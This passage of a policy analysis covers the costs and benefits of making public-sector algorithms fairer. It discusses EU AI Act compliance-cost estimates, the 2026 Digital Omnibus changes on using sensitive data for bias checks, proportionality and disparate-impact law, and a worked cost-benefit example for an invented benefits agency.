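1. They chose a reference system worth €170,000, because a customised system typically cost $100,000 to $300,000. A system costing €340,000 counts as two.
2. They listed the tasks needed for each requirement and took the time for each task from the German government's standard tables.
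3. They multiplied the hours by €32, the average EU wage in information and communication, and added the cost of extra staff, software and outside testing.

| Requirement | Minutes of work | Labour | Extra staff, software and services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | None priced | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 6,800 | €3,627 | None priced | €3,627 |
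| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

Experts at the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate would raise the total to about €40,300, or 24 per cent of the system's value. The estimate also excludes external legal advice, because its cost varies so much between companies.

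The method treats compliance costs as rising in line with development costs, which is a poor assumption for fairness work. The number of people an auditor must check depends on the number of groups and the size of the gap between them, so a model that cost €20,000 can need as large an audit as one that cost €2 million.

### Three hours for a broader dataset

The training-data requirement included a duty to use datasets that properly reflect gender, ethnicity and other possible grounds of discrimination. The study divides the work into nine tasks. Testing takes the longest, at 1,685 minutes. Making sure the dataset is broad enough takes 180 minutes and costs €96. Correcting biases and specifying whether the system will keep learning after release together take 390 minutes and cost €208. The nine tasks add up to 4,700.5 minutes, 480 fewer than the stated total, and the study does not explain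 the difference.

None of this pays for recruiting people from under-represented groups. The training-data table lists "additional data procurement" as a likely expense but gives no price. A later table totalling all five requirements includes €500 for additional data. But the human-oversight table lists that €500 as the price of software, and the total counts it only once, so one of the two labels must be wrong.

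Even if the €500 were for data, it would pay for only about seven hours of transcribed speech at the Kenyan rates given earlier and the study's own exchange rate. The first 50 hours brought most of the improvement for Kinyarwanda, and that much speech would cost about €3,400, more than the study's whole allowance for training data. In the earlier audit example, detecting a five-point gap in the finished model cost about £27,000 at £20 a case, roughly the study's allowance for all five requirements.

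The €2,763 is therefore an estimate of the cost of the staff time needed to manage and test data a company already has, so an agency should not use it as a budget for representative data.

### From one system to the whole market

To estimate the cost for the EU as a whole, Renda and colleagues first subtracted the cost of work that companies would do anyway, such as checking accuracy. They expected this to reduce the cost per system by 36 per cent by 2025, to €18,629. The reduction is a rough guess, based on an index of how much data each industry uses and an assumption that no industry could save more than half.

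They then divided forecasts of EU spending on AI in 2025, which ranged from €31.7 billion to €66.3 billion, by €170,000. This gave about 186,000 to 390,000 systems. If a tenth were high-risk, compliance would cost between €347 million and €726 million that year. The Commission thought 5 to 15 per cent of systems might be high-risk, which would widen the range to between €174 million and €1.1 billion.

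The study calls the cost per system annual, but it multiplies that cost only by the number of systems developed that year. If a company had to repeat the work every year, the total would also need to include older systems still in use.

The Commission published lower cost estimates than its contractors. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4 to 5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, and that verification would cost another 2 to 5 per cent. The Commission's own quality reviewers rejected a first draft of the assessment, partly because it did not show how large the costs were for the systems covered. They approved the second draft, but still objected in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) that it did not justify its cost levels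 or give their sources, and asked why they differed from the supporting study.

### The dispute over €31 billion

The largest figure in the public debate came from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and said that a small company with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000, about 40 per cent of its profits. He also expected the law to reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent.

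In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS replied that Mueller had misused its study. It objected mainly that the 17 per cent figure applies only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that do none of the required work already. Mueller had probably applied it to all AI spending.

The study's tables support this explanation. Its highest projections for 2021 to 2025 total €31.3 billion if the law covers every AI system and no allowance is made for existing practice. They total €2.4 billion if the law covers a tenth of systems and the allowance is included. Most of the thirteenfold difference comes from how many systems the law covers.

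The law covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, and leaves out most other software. Mueller argued that coverage would be wide, counting more than a third of the economy outside finance as high-risk. Even if 35 per cent of all AI systems were high-risk, the study's upper estimate for 2025 would be €2.5 billion, less than a quarter of Mueller's.

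His figure for small companies is easier to defend as a worst case. The study estimated that setting up a quality management system, the documented internal procedures the law requires from providers of high-risk systems, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest setup estimate plus one year of maintenance comes to about €400,000. A company that already has such procedures would pay much less, and one with several products could spread the cost across them.

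The dispute did not improve the cost estimate for fairness, because both sides used the same cost per system, which included three hours for a broader dataset.

### Benefits marked "not quantifiable"

Neither the study nor the European Commission put a value on fairer decisions. In a table of benefits attached to its reviewers' opinion, the Commission lists "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable". In a note, it defines this as impossible to calculate and gives the value of avoiding infringements of fundamental rights as an example. It lists trust and legal certainty as benefits that could in theory be calculated with much more data.

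"Impossible" is too strong, because researchers have valued some of the consequences of unfair decisions, such as missed diagnoses and refused loans, even though nobody can price a right. The Commission could also have calculated a switching value, the point at which the benefits of the rules equal their cost. If one wrongful decision does €1,000 of harm, compliance at €18,629 a year covers its cost once it prevents 19 such decisions a year. In the invented benefits agency, the model wrongly flagged 128 claimants, so the rules would have to prevent about 15 per cent of these errors. Officials could have debated whether that was realistic for a typical high-risk system.

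The Dutch government's maximum budget for the childcare benefits recovery, €11.6 billion, would cover the study's upper estimate for the whole EU for 16 years. An assessment that leaves benefits uncounted can therefore omit very large sums, but this comparison doesn't show that the law is worth its cost, because fairer software alone would not have prevented the scandal.

### The law since July 2026

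The original act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias, as van Bekkum explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024). Providers are the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market. This requirement was to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rules for high-risk uses such as assessing students now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Existing systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so a benefits agency with an existing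 model may have almost four years to do so.

The amendment also widened the permission to use sensitive data, which EU law calls special categories, such as ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so the nationality records that Amsterdam used fell under the ordinary data protection rules.

Under the old Article 10(5), only providers of high-risk systems could use the permission. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the act, extending the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. An agency that bought its model from a supplier can now check for bias against ethnic minorities itself. The legislators reasoned that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, and that tools outside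 the high-risk list, such as those that score applicants for permits, can still exclude people from public services.

Besides the strict-necessity and deletion rules described earlier, several conditions have practical costs:

- The organisation must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- It must limit reuse, control who has access and replace names with codes or use similar protection.
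- It may not transfer the data to other parties or give them access.
- It must record why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties appears to rule out one of the privacy protections described earlier, sending records to a trusted third party for an audit. An agency that relies on Article 4a may therefore have to employ its own analysts.

A sample-size calculation could help an agency prove strict necessity. If a small sample would reveal the gap, an agency that collected every claimant's ethnicity would have trouble explaining why it needed the extra data.

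The regulation states that Article 4a's permission for the newly covered organisations "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that obligation once the postponed rules apply. A company with a lower-risk system can legally leave a fairness gap unmeasured, unless another law requires it to check.

### Objections from regulators and campaigners

The EU's two main data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, supported the wider permission in principle. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) accepted that using sensitive data creates risks for the people concerned, but noted that uncorrected bias could harm many more. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted the permission limited to cases where the possible harm was serious enough.

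The authorities also objected to the Commission's draft because it replaced "strictly necessary" with the weaker "necessary". The final law restored the stricter wording. It also limits the permission to biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This partly provides the limit the authorities wanted, though almost any gap in a decision about people could arguably qualify.

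Civil society groups opposed the change altogether. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, argues that the change will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The groups consider replacing names with codes inadequate, because advanced AI tools can identify people from the remaining details. They also see a gap in oversight. Most of the act's other requirements don't apply to systems outside the high-risk list, so an authority may have little information about such a system and find it hard to discover that a company is misusing ethnicity records.

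This last objection is the hardest to answer. Article 4a requires organisations to document their reasons, but someone has to inspect the documents. The cost of the permission therefore includes the cost of supervision by data protection authorities, which would not appear in an agency's own budget.

EDRi also criticises the delay, which gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline, and objects that the Commission reopened the law without a robust impact assessment. Such an assessment might have compared providers' savings with the harm to people wrongly investigated. As a rough example, at the 2021 study's figure of €18,629 a year, a 16-month delay saves a provider about €25,000. If compliance would have prevented the wrongful investigation of 36 people a year, the delay means 48 more people are wrongly investigated. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile only if each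 wrongful investigation does less than about €520 of harm.

### Proportionality in Europe

Courts and regulators often have to weigh such interests without putting a price on them. Under European law, a measure that restricts a fundamental right must be proportionate. It must have a legitimate aim, be capable of achieving that aim, do no more harm than any available alternative that would work as well, and not cause harm that is excessive in relation to the aim.

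EU equality law has a similar test for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group, such as people of one ethnic origin, at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

Suppose the invented benefits agency had to defend its model, which flagged 40 per cent of correct claims in the smaller group and 10 per cent in the larger one. Recovering overpayments is a legitimate aim, and the model does find errors. But the agency would struggle to show that the original model was necessary if it could have narrowed the gap by retraining the model for £18,000 and still found nearly as many errors.

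A cost-benefit analysis could provide much of the evidence for this argument, including the alternatives considered and the errors each would cause, but it could not settle the case. The EU's Court of Justice has held in sex discrimination cases that saving money cannot by itself justify indirect discrimination, although budgets may influence a government's choice of social policy. An agency that rejected mitigation only because it cost more than the harm it would prevent might therefore lose even if its calculations were correct.

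Unlike cost-benefit analysis, proportionality protects a small group even when its losses are smaller than the total benefit to everyone else, but it doesn't specify how to weigh, say, 36 wrongful investigations against 54 missed errors. Two judges could apply the same test to the same figures and disagree. Amsterdam's Participation Council and city staff similarly disagreed about whether Smart Check's use of personal data was disproportionate.

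### Less discriminatory alternatives in the United States

American law has a more structured test, which is clearest in employment. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a practice can be illegal because of its disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. A case has three stages:

1. The worker or applicant shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact, often with the help of selection rates.
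2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Courts consider cost mainly at the third stage. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices wrote that the cost and other burdens of an alternative help determine whether it would be equally effective. They gave no formula, so a court might accept a small expense and reject a large one without stating a limit.

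Algorithms make this stage more important because engineers can often produce equally accurate alternatives cheaply. If one of them discriminates less, the employer has little reason to refuse it. But the worker has to identify the alternative, usually without access to the model or the data. A routine search by the employer would cost much less than a search by experts on both sides of a lawsuit.

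The federal government has largely withdrawn from enforcing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for programmes that receive federal money. Individuals could not sue under those rules and had depended on the government to enforce them. Neither step changed Title VII, which lets workers bring their own cases, and some states have similar laws.

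If a cost-benefit analysis counts avoided legal risk as a gain, bias mitigation looks less worthwhile to a company when the government stops bringing cases, because the expected legal cost of a biased algorithm falls. The harm to the people the algorithm misjudges stays the same, so an analyst working for the public should count that harm directly rather than use likely fines or damages to measure it.

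### California's estimate

California came closer than the EU to estimating the benefits of its rules in money. In 2024 its privacy agency estimated that draft rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The agency also put a dollar value on the cybercrime the rules would prevent, for which there are records of financial losses, but it described the benefit of less discrimination only in words.

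Such a mixture can also mislead. A reader may take the total for the value of the whole package, although savings from better cybersecurity could determine whether a rule on automated decisions passes the comparison. The agency later narrowed the rules before adopting them in 2025. An estimate of this kind counts the lower compliance cost as a saving but omits the protection that some people lose.

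### A tool that divides benefits by group

The World Bank has supported a tool that could fill part of this gap. Mahony, Manning and Wong (2023), in *Weighting Justice Reform Costs and Benefits Using Machine Learning*, criticise the usual practice of comparing a programme's average benefit with its average cost. Their online tool estimates costs and benefits separately for different social groups.

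An average gain can hide losses to some people. If 1,000 people in a larger group each gain £80 from a new screening system and 200 people in a smaller group each lose £100, the average is a gain of £50 per person. When the results are broken down by group, a policy maker can see who loses and then apply income weights like those in British guidance.

According to the World Bank's *How can we reverse AI bias for inclusive policies?*, the tool can check whether a project fits its budget, compare its cost with the savings from avoided crimes, calculate the cost per crime prevented, or do a full cost-benefit analysis, which can include wider benefits such as people feeling safer.

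Mahony and colleagues tested the method on a crime prevention programme in Australia and found that groups of participants changed their behaviour in different ways, so the benefits were unevenly spread. The World Bank also reports using it for legal aid policy. Both are public programmes, and there is no published case of anyone using the method to judge whether making an algorithm fairer is worth the cost.

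The machine learning in the paper's title refers to modules planned for the tool itself, which would fill in missing data, detect anomalies and improve predictions of costs and benefits. These modules could cause the problem the tool is meant to reveal. If records on a small group are missing and the software fills them in from patterns in the larger group, the two groups' benefits will look more alike than they are.

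An agency could still use the existing version for bias mitigation by treating the fairer algorithm as the programme and the current one as the alternative. It would have to supply the number of errors in each group under both algorithms, the harm each kind of error does, and the cost of the change.

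## A cost-benefit calculation worked through

The following case is invented. An agency screens 100,000 benefit applicants a year, 95,000 from group A and 5,000 from group B. It uses a model to decide whom to investigate, and it wrongly investigates 6 per cent of group A and 12 per cent of group B. Both percentages are shares of all applicants in the group, as in Amsterdam's fairness measure. Each wrongful investigation does €400 of harm to the applicant through delayed payments, lost time and worry.

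The agency could reweight its training data, or it could collect 3,000 new records from group B and retrain the model. It expects either version to stay in use for four years.

| | No change | Reweighting | New records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, paid once | | €60,000 | €220,000 |
| Wrongly investigated in A, per year | 5,700 (6%) | 5,890 (6.2%) | 5,700 (6%) |
| Wrongly investigated in B, per year | 600 (12%) | 450 (9%) | 350 (7%) |
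| Total per year | 6,300 | 6,340 | 6,050 |
| Fairness gap (points) | 6 | 2.8 | 1 |

### From people to a net value

The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the people affected. The new records spare 250 members of B a year. Reweighting spares 150 members of B but harms 190 more members of A.
2. Multiply by the harm. At €400 each, the new records gain €100,000 a year and reweighting loses €16,000.
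3. Discount future years. At 3.5 per cent, €1 of benefit is worth €0.966 today if it comes in one year, €0.934 in two, €0.902 in three and €0.871 in four. These add up to 3.673, so four years of benefits from the new records are worth about €367,000 today. Four years of losses from reweighting come to about €59,000.
4. Subtract the cost. The new records have a net value of about €147,000, and reweighting has one of about −€119,000.

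The 3.5 per cent discount rate is the British government's standard rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, explain that it consists of 0.5 per cent for impatience, 2 per cent for expected growth in living standards and 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe. Their independent review recommends 3 per cent for standard projects of up to 30 years. The lower rate would add only about €4,000 to the value of the new records, because the benefits arrive soon.

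These results give everyone equal weight. If harm to a member of B has a weight of w, reweighting breaks even when

(150 × w − 190) × €400 × 3.673 = €60,000

B would need a weight of about 1.54 to offset the harm to A and recover the €60,000. A weight of 1.27 would offset the harm alone. Under the British income formula, B would have a weight of 1.54 if its members' incomes were about 72 per cent of the median and everyone else had a weight of 1. Freeman and Groom recommend lowering the elasticity in that formula from 1.3 to 1.25, which would barely change the result.

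Reweighting is better than doing nothing at any weight above 1.54, but buying the new records is better still. At 1.54, where reweighting only breaks even, the records are worth about €345,000. Reweighting is therefore mainly of interest to an agency that can't afford or obtain the records.

The result for reweighting also depends heavily on its effect on group A. If A's rate rose to 6.1 per cent instead of 6.2, reweighting would pass with no extra weight on B. But the agency would struggle to confirm such a small rise. By the usual formula for fairness audits, distinguishing 6 from 6.2 per cent takes about 225,000 people under each model, more than four years of applicants from A. The agency would need far fewer if it ran both models on the same applicants.

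### Switching values

The table gives the switching value of each assumption about the new records, with the others held fixed.

| Assumption | Value used | Switching value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrongful investigation | €400 | €240 |
| Group B's rate afterwards | 7% | 9% |
| Cost of the records | €220,000 | €367,000 |
| Time in use | 4 years | About 2 years and 4 months |

If officials agree that a wrongful investigation does at least €240 of harm, they don't need to settle whether the right figure is €400 or €600. How long the model will stay in use is a more serious worry, since a change in benefit rules could make it obsolete within two years.

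Several assumptions can be wrong at once. *The Green Book 2026* tells officials to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates to correct for optimism bias, the proven tendency of such estimates to be too hopeful. If the records cost a quarter more than planned and the benefits were a quarter smaller, the project would almost exactly break even.

### What a pilot is worth

A model can also do well in tests and then fail in use, as Amsterdam's did. Suppose there is an even chance that B's rate stays at 12 per cent once the retrained model goes live. The agency then gains €147,000 or loses €220,000, for an average loss of about €36,000. It should not buy the records unless the chance of success is at least 60 per cent or B has a weight of at least 1.2.

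A pilot would let the agency find out whether going ahead is worthwhile before it commits. If the pilot were always right, the agency would go ahead half of the time and gain €147,000, and otherwise stop and lose nothing, for an average gain of about €74,000. Without a pilot, the agency's best choice is to do nothing, which is worth zero, so it should pay at most about €74,000 for one.

A real pilot can give the wrong result. Distinguishing a rate of 12 per cent from one of 7 per cent takes about 535 members of B under each model. A pilot of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement and a 2.5 per cent chance of showing one that doesn't exist. It is worth about €56,000, and checking the 1,070 cases at €20 each would cost about €21,000, so its net value is about €35,000.

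However, the agency has to buy some records before it can test a model trained on them, and it loses that money if it stops after the pilot, which it would do 59 per cent of the time. The remaining €35,000 therefore covers the expected loss on a first batch costing up to about €59,000, or roughly 800 records. A model trained on 800 new records would probably improve less than one trained on 3,000, so the pilot might miss a gain that the full purchase would deliver.

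The pilot may also harm people. If the new model works, about 27 people in the half that uses the old model will face a wrongful investigation that the new one would have prevented.

### Costs and benefits outside the calculation

The €147,000 figure is based on the retrained model finding as many genuine errors in claims as before, and it excludes the cost of maintaining the model. If missed errors and maintenance together cost more than about €40,000 a year, the net value disappears.

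The people who supply the 3,000 records give up some privacy. The project's net value is €49 per person, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the average person needed more than that to accept the loss of privacy.

The calculation also leaves out the agency's own staff time, which understates the project's benefits. If a wrongful investigation takes €300 of an investigator's time, sparing 250 people saves €75,000 a year, or €275,000 over the four years at today's value. The agency's savings alone would then cover the cost of the records. The saving is real only if the agency uses the freed time for something else or employs fewer investigators.

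*The Green Book 2026* tells officials to list effects they can't price, such as humiliation and stigma, in the same table as the monetary results, the risks, the cost to the public sector and the effects on different groups. The benefits of the new records are 1.67 times their costs, but *The Green Book* also says that the government does not choose projects by this ratio alone.

### Spending the money on staff

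The €220,000 would also pay for a caseworker at about €60,000 a year for four years. Suppose half of the model's flags are wrong in each group, so that it flags 12,600 people a year. A caseworker who rereads ten files a day before investigations begin could check about 2,200 flagged files a year, including 1,100 that were wrongly flagged. To spare as many people as the new records would, the caseworker would have to recognise 250 of those 1,100, or 23 per cent.

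If the files are a random selection, only about 24 of the 250 people spared will be from group B. The total harm avoided is the same, but B's rate falls only from 12 to 11.5 per cent. A policy maker who gives B any extra weight should prefer the records, if they work. The caseworker could instead read only B's files and would then have to clear 42 per cent of the wrongful flags. However, checking one group more carefully than another may be unlawful.

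Hiring is easier to reverse, an advantage the totals don't show. The agency can end the post after a year if it achieves little, but it can't recover money spent on records. But caseworkers may have biases of their own, so the agency would need to check their decisions by group too.

### Spending it on more places

When an algorithm hands out something useful, such as tutoring or a cash payment, the agency can also spend the money on serving more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two uses with a prediction-access ratio:

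ratio = gain from slightly more places ÷ gain from slightly better prediction

Adding places is the better purchase if its cost, divided by the cost of improving the prediction, is below this ratio. In a model where individual benefits follow a bell-shaped distribution and places are scarce, the ratio is roughly γ/α, where α is the share of the population the programme can serve and γ is the square root of the share of the variation in benefits that the predictor explains.

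For example, suppose a programme serves 2 per cent of people and its predictor explains 4 per cent of the variation. Then γ is 0.2 and the ratio is about 10, so serving one more percentage point of the population does about ten times as much good as raising γ from 0.20 to 0.21. Even though the predictor is weak, the agency should add places rather than improve it, unless the places cost more than ten times as much as that improvement.

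Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They wanted to identify people who would stay unemployed for more than a year, about 15 per cent of cases. Their model explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people were out of work. Using it, an employment office that could screen a tenth of jobseekers would find 28 per cent of those at risk, and one that could screen a quarter would find 56 per cent. Replacing the model with a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper lowered the number found by only 1 to 8 per cent.

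The German study concludes that better prediction matters most when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything. Most systems fall in between, which favours adding capacity. But a model that is adequate on average may explain almost nothing about a small group, and better data on that group could be worth buying before more capacity. The study did not compare groups, so this last point is an inference from its theory.

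These results do not apply to the invented agency's investigations. Perdomo limits the theory to goods that benefit most of the people who receive them, and the German study assumes that screening someone by mistake does no harm. Paying for more of the agency's investigations would wrongly burden more people.

The answer also depends on how much the policy maker cares about the very poorest. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a cash programme using survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. Collecting the data to assess one household's poverty cost $13, and each payment was $100. When they counted the number of poor households reached, a programme with data on 20 per cent of households and payments for 5 per cent was already balanced, and both shares should grow together as the budget rose. When they instead used a welfare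 function with the same form as alpha fairness and an α of 3, much of the initial budget should go on data. Officials therefore can't say whether to buy more data or fund more payments until they agree on a welfare function.

A cheaper option is to choose whole neighbourhoods and collect no data on individuals. Suppose a neighbourhood has 5,000 households, 3,000 of them in need, and the Ethiopian prices apply. With a budget of $100,000, the agency can make 1,000 payments at random and reach about 600 households in need. Surveying everyone would cost $65,000 and leave enough for only 350 payments. Even if it identified need perfectly, the survey would be worthwhile only if the budget exceeded about $162,500.

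Jacobsen and Kohli reach similar conclusions with a more general model in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026). Choosing groups works better than choosing individuals when budgets are small, data are expensive, individual need is hard to predict and inequality between groups is high. They also require that the allocation reveal little about any one person, and find that how strict this privacy rule is hardly affects which approach is better.

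### Fewer places refused, or less bias

Adding places can narrow a gap between groups as well as help more people. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models a contest in which one group expects to gain less from being selected, for instance because its members earn less afterwards. Members of that group therefore put in less effort, and fewer are selected even though the selection treats everyone alike. The organiser can narrow the gap by admitting more people or by spending money to raise what the disadvantaged group expects to gain.

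The researchers fitted the model to an Indian engineering entrance examination in 2024. About 28.9 per cent of men and 19.4 per cent of women qualified, so the women's rate was 0.67 times the men's. Admitting more people was the cheapest way to raise this ratio to any target up to 0.92. For higher targets, reducing the difference in expected gains was cheaper.

The 0.92 depends heavily on invented costs. Under the model's formulas, reaching even a ratio of 0.8 by adding places alone would mean qualifying 38 per cent of candidates instead of 27 per cent. If reducing the difference in expectations cost half as much as the researchers assumed, it would be cheaper than adding places even for that target. The model also attributes the whole gap between men and women to what they expect to gain, an assumption the examination results can't confirm. It is mainly useful as a reminder to agencies that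 a gap may start before anyone applies, where neither reweighting nor new records would address it.

### Changing the institution instead

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks all these comparisons can start from too narrow a question. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness belongs to a whole decision-making system, including its staff, rules and appeals, and that an algorithm's error rates are weak evidence of it. His main example is automated hiring tests. Sellers advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no seller that has allowed an independent check of whether its product predicts job performance. One video tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when journalists added a bookshelf to the background. He argues that if such a tool merely covers up a broken hiring process, making the tool fairer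 does not fix that process.

He considers the lack of explanations and appeals a root cause of wrongful accusations of welfare fraud. The invented agency could write to everyone it flags and let them correct their records before an investigation starts. At €20 for each of the 12,600 people flagged, this would cost €252,000 a year and break even if it stopped one wrongful investigation in ten. If it stopped one in five, it would spare 1,260 people a year, and its net value over four years would be about €926,000, six times that of the new records.

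Yet members of B would still be twice as likely as members of A to face a wrongful investigation, at 9.6 against 4.8 per cent. An agency that looked only for ways to close the gap could overlook the reform that helps most people in both groups. The agency would also have to check that members of B found the letters as easy to answer as members of A did, since poor language skills or distrust of officials could raise the ratio.

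Narayanan praises one cost-benefit analysis, a study by Stevenson and Mayson that asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does so much harm that no existing risk score can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. A comparison of two detention algorithms would not have raised that possibility. He also notes that few researchers have measured what human oversight and appeals cost, so an agency considering them will have to collect its own figures.

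His case is weaker on whether small repairs prevent larger ones. Many scholars assert that they do, but he accepts that this is hard to test. An agency can both send letters and use the new records. If letters stopped a fifth of the wrongful investigations whichever model was in use, the new records would spare 200 people a year instead of 250 and would still be worth about €74,000.

### When the calculation should not decide

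If the law forbids the difference between the groups, the agency must reduce it even when every remedy costs more than the harm it prevents. The agency can then use the figures to choose among lawful remedies. Over four years, reweighting costs €100 for each member of group B spared and the new records cost €220, but reweighting also leads to 760 more wrongful investigations in group A.

*The Green Book 2026* also rules out any option that fails to meet the stated objectives, whatever its net value. If ministers had promised to bring the gap below two points, the letters alone would not be enough, even though they have the highest value.

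An average can hide severe harm to a few households. If one wrongful investigation in 1,000 ruins a household at a cost of €100,000, that adds only €100 to the average harm per wrongful investigation. At that rate, wrongful investigations under the present model would ruin about six households a year, and a government may reasonably refuse to accept their losses in exchange for small savings for everyone else.

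Someone with the proper authority needs to choose the weight. The calculation favors reweighting at a weight of 1.6 but not at 1.5, and no data can show which weight is right. Narayanan objects to leaving such choices to the engineers who build a model, and thinks democratic politics should settle how large a disparity is acceptable. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed in 1959 that people discover their values by choosing between actual policies. Officials could therefore ask elected representatives whether to spare 150 people in one group if doing so harms 190 in the other.

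Finally, the activity the algorithm supports may be wrong. Narayanan asks whether it would be just to jail people for crimes they might commit if the risk scores showed no racial disparity at all. Someone who thinks it would be unjust has no reason to accept a fairer score simply because its benefits exceed its costs.
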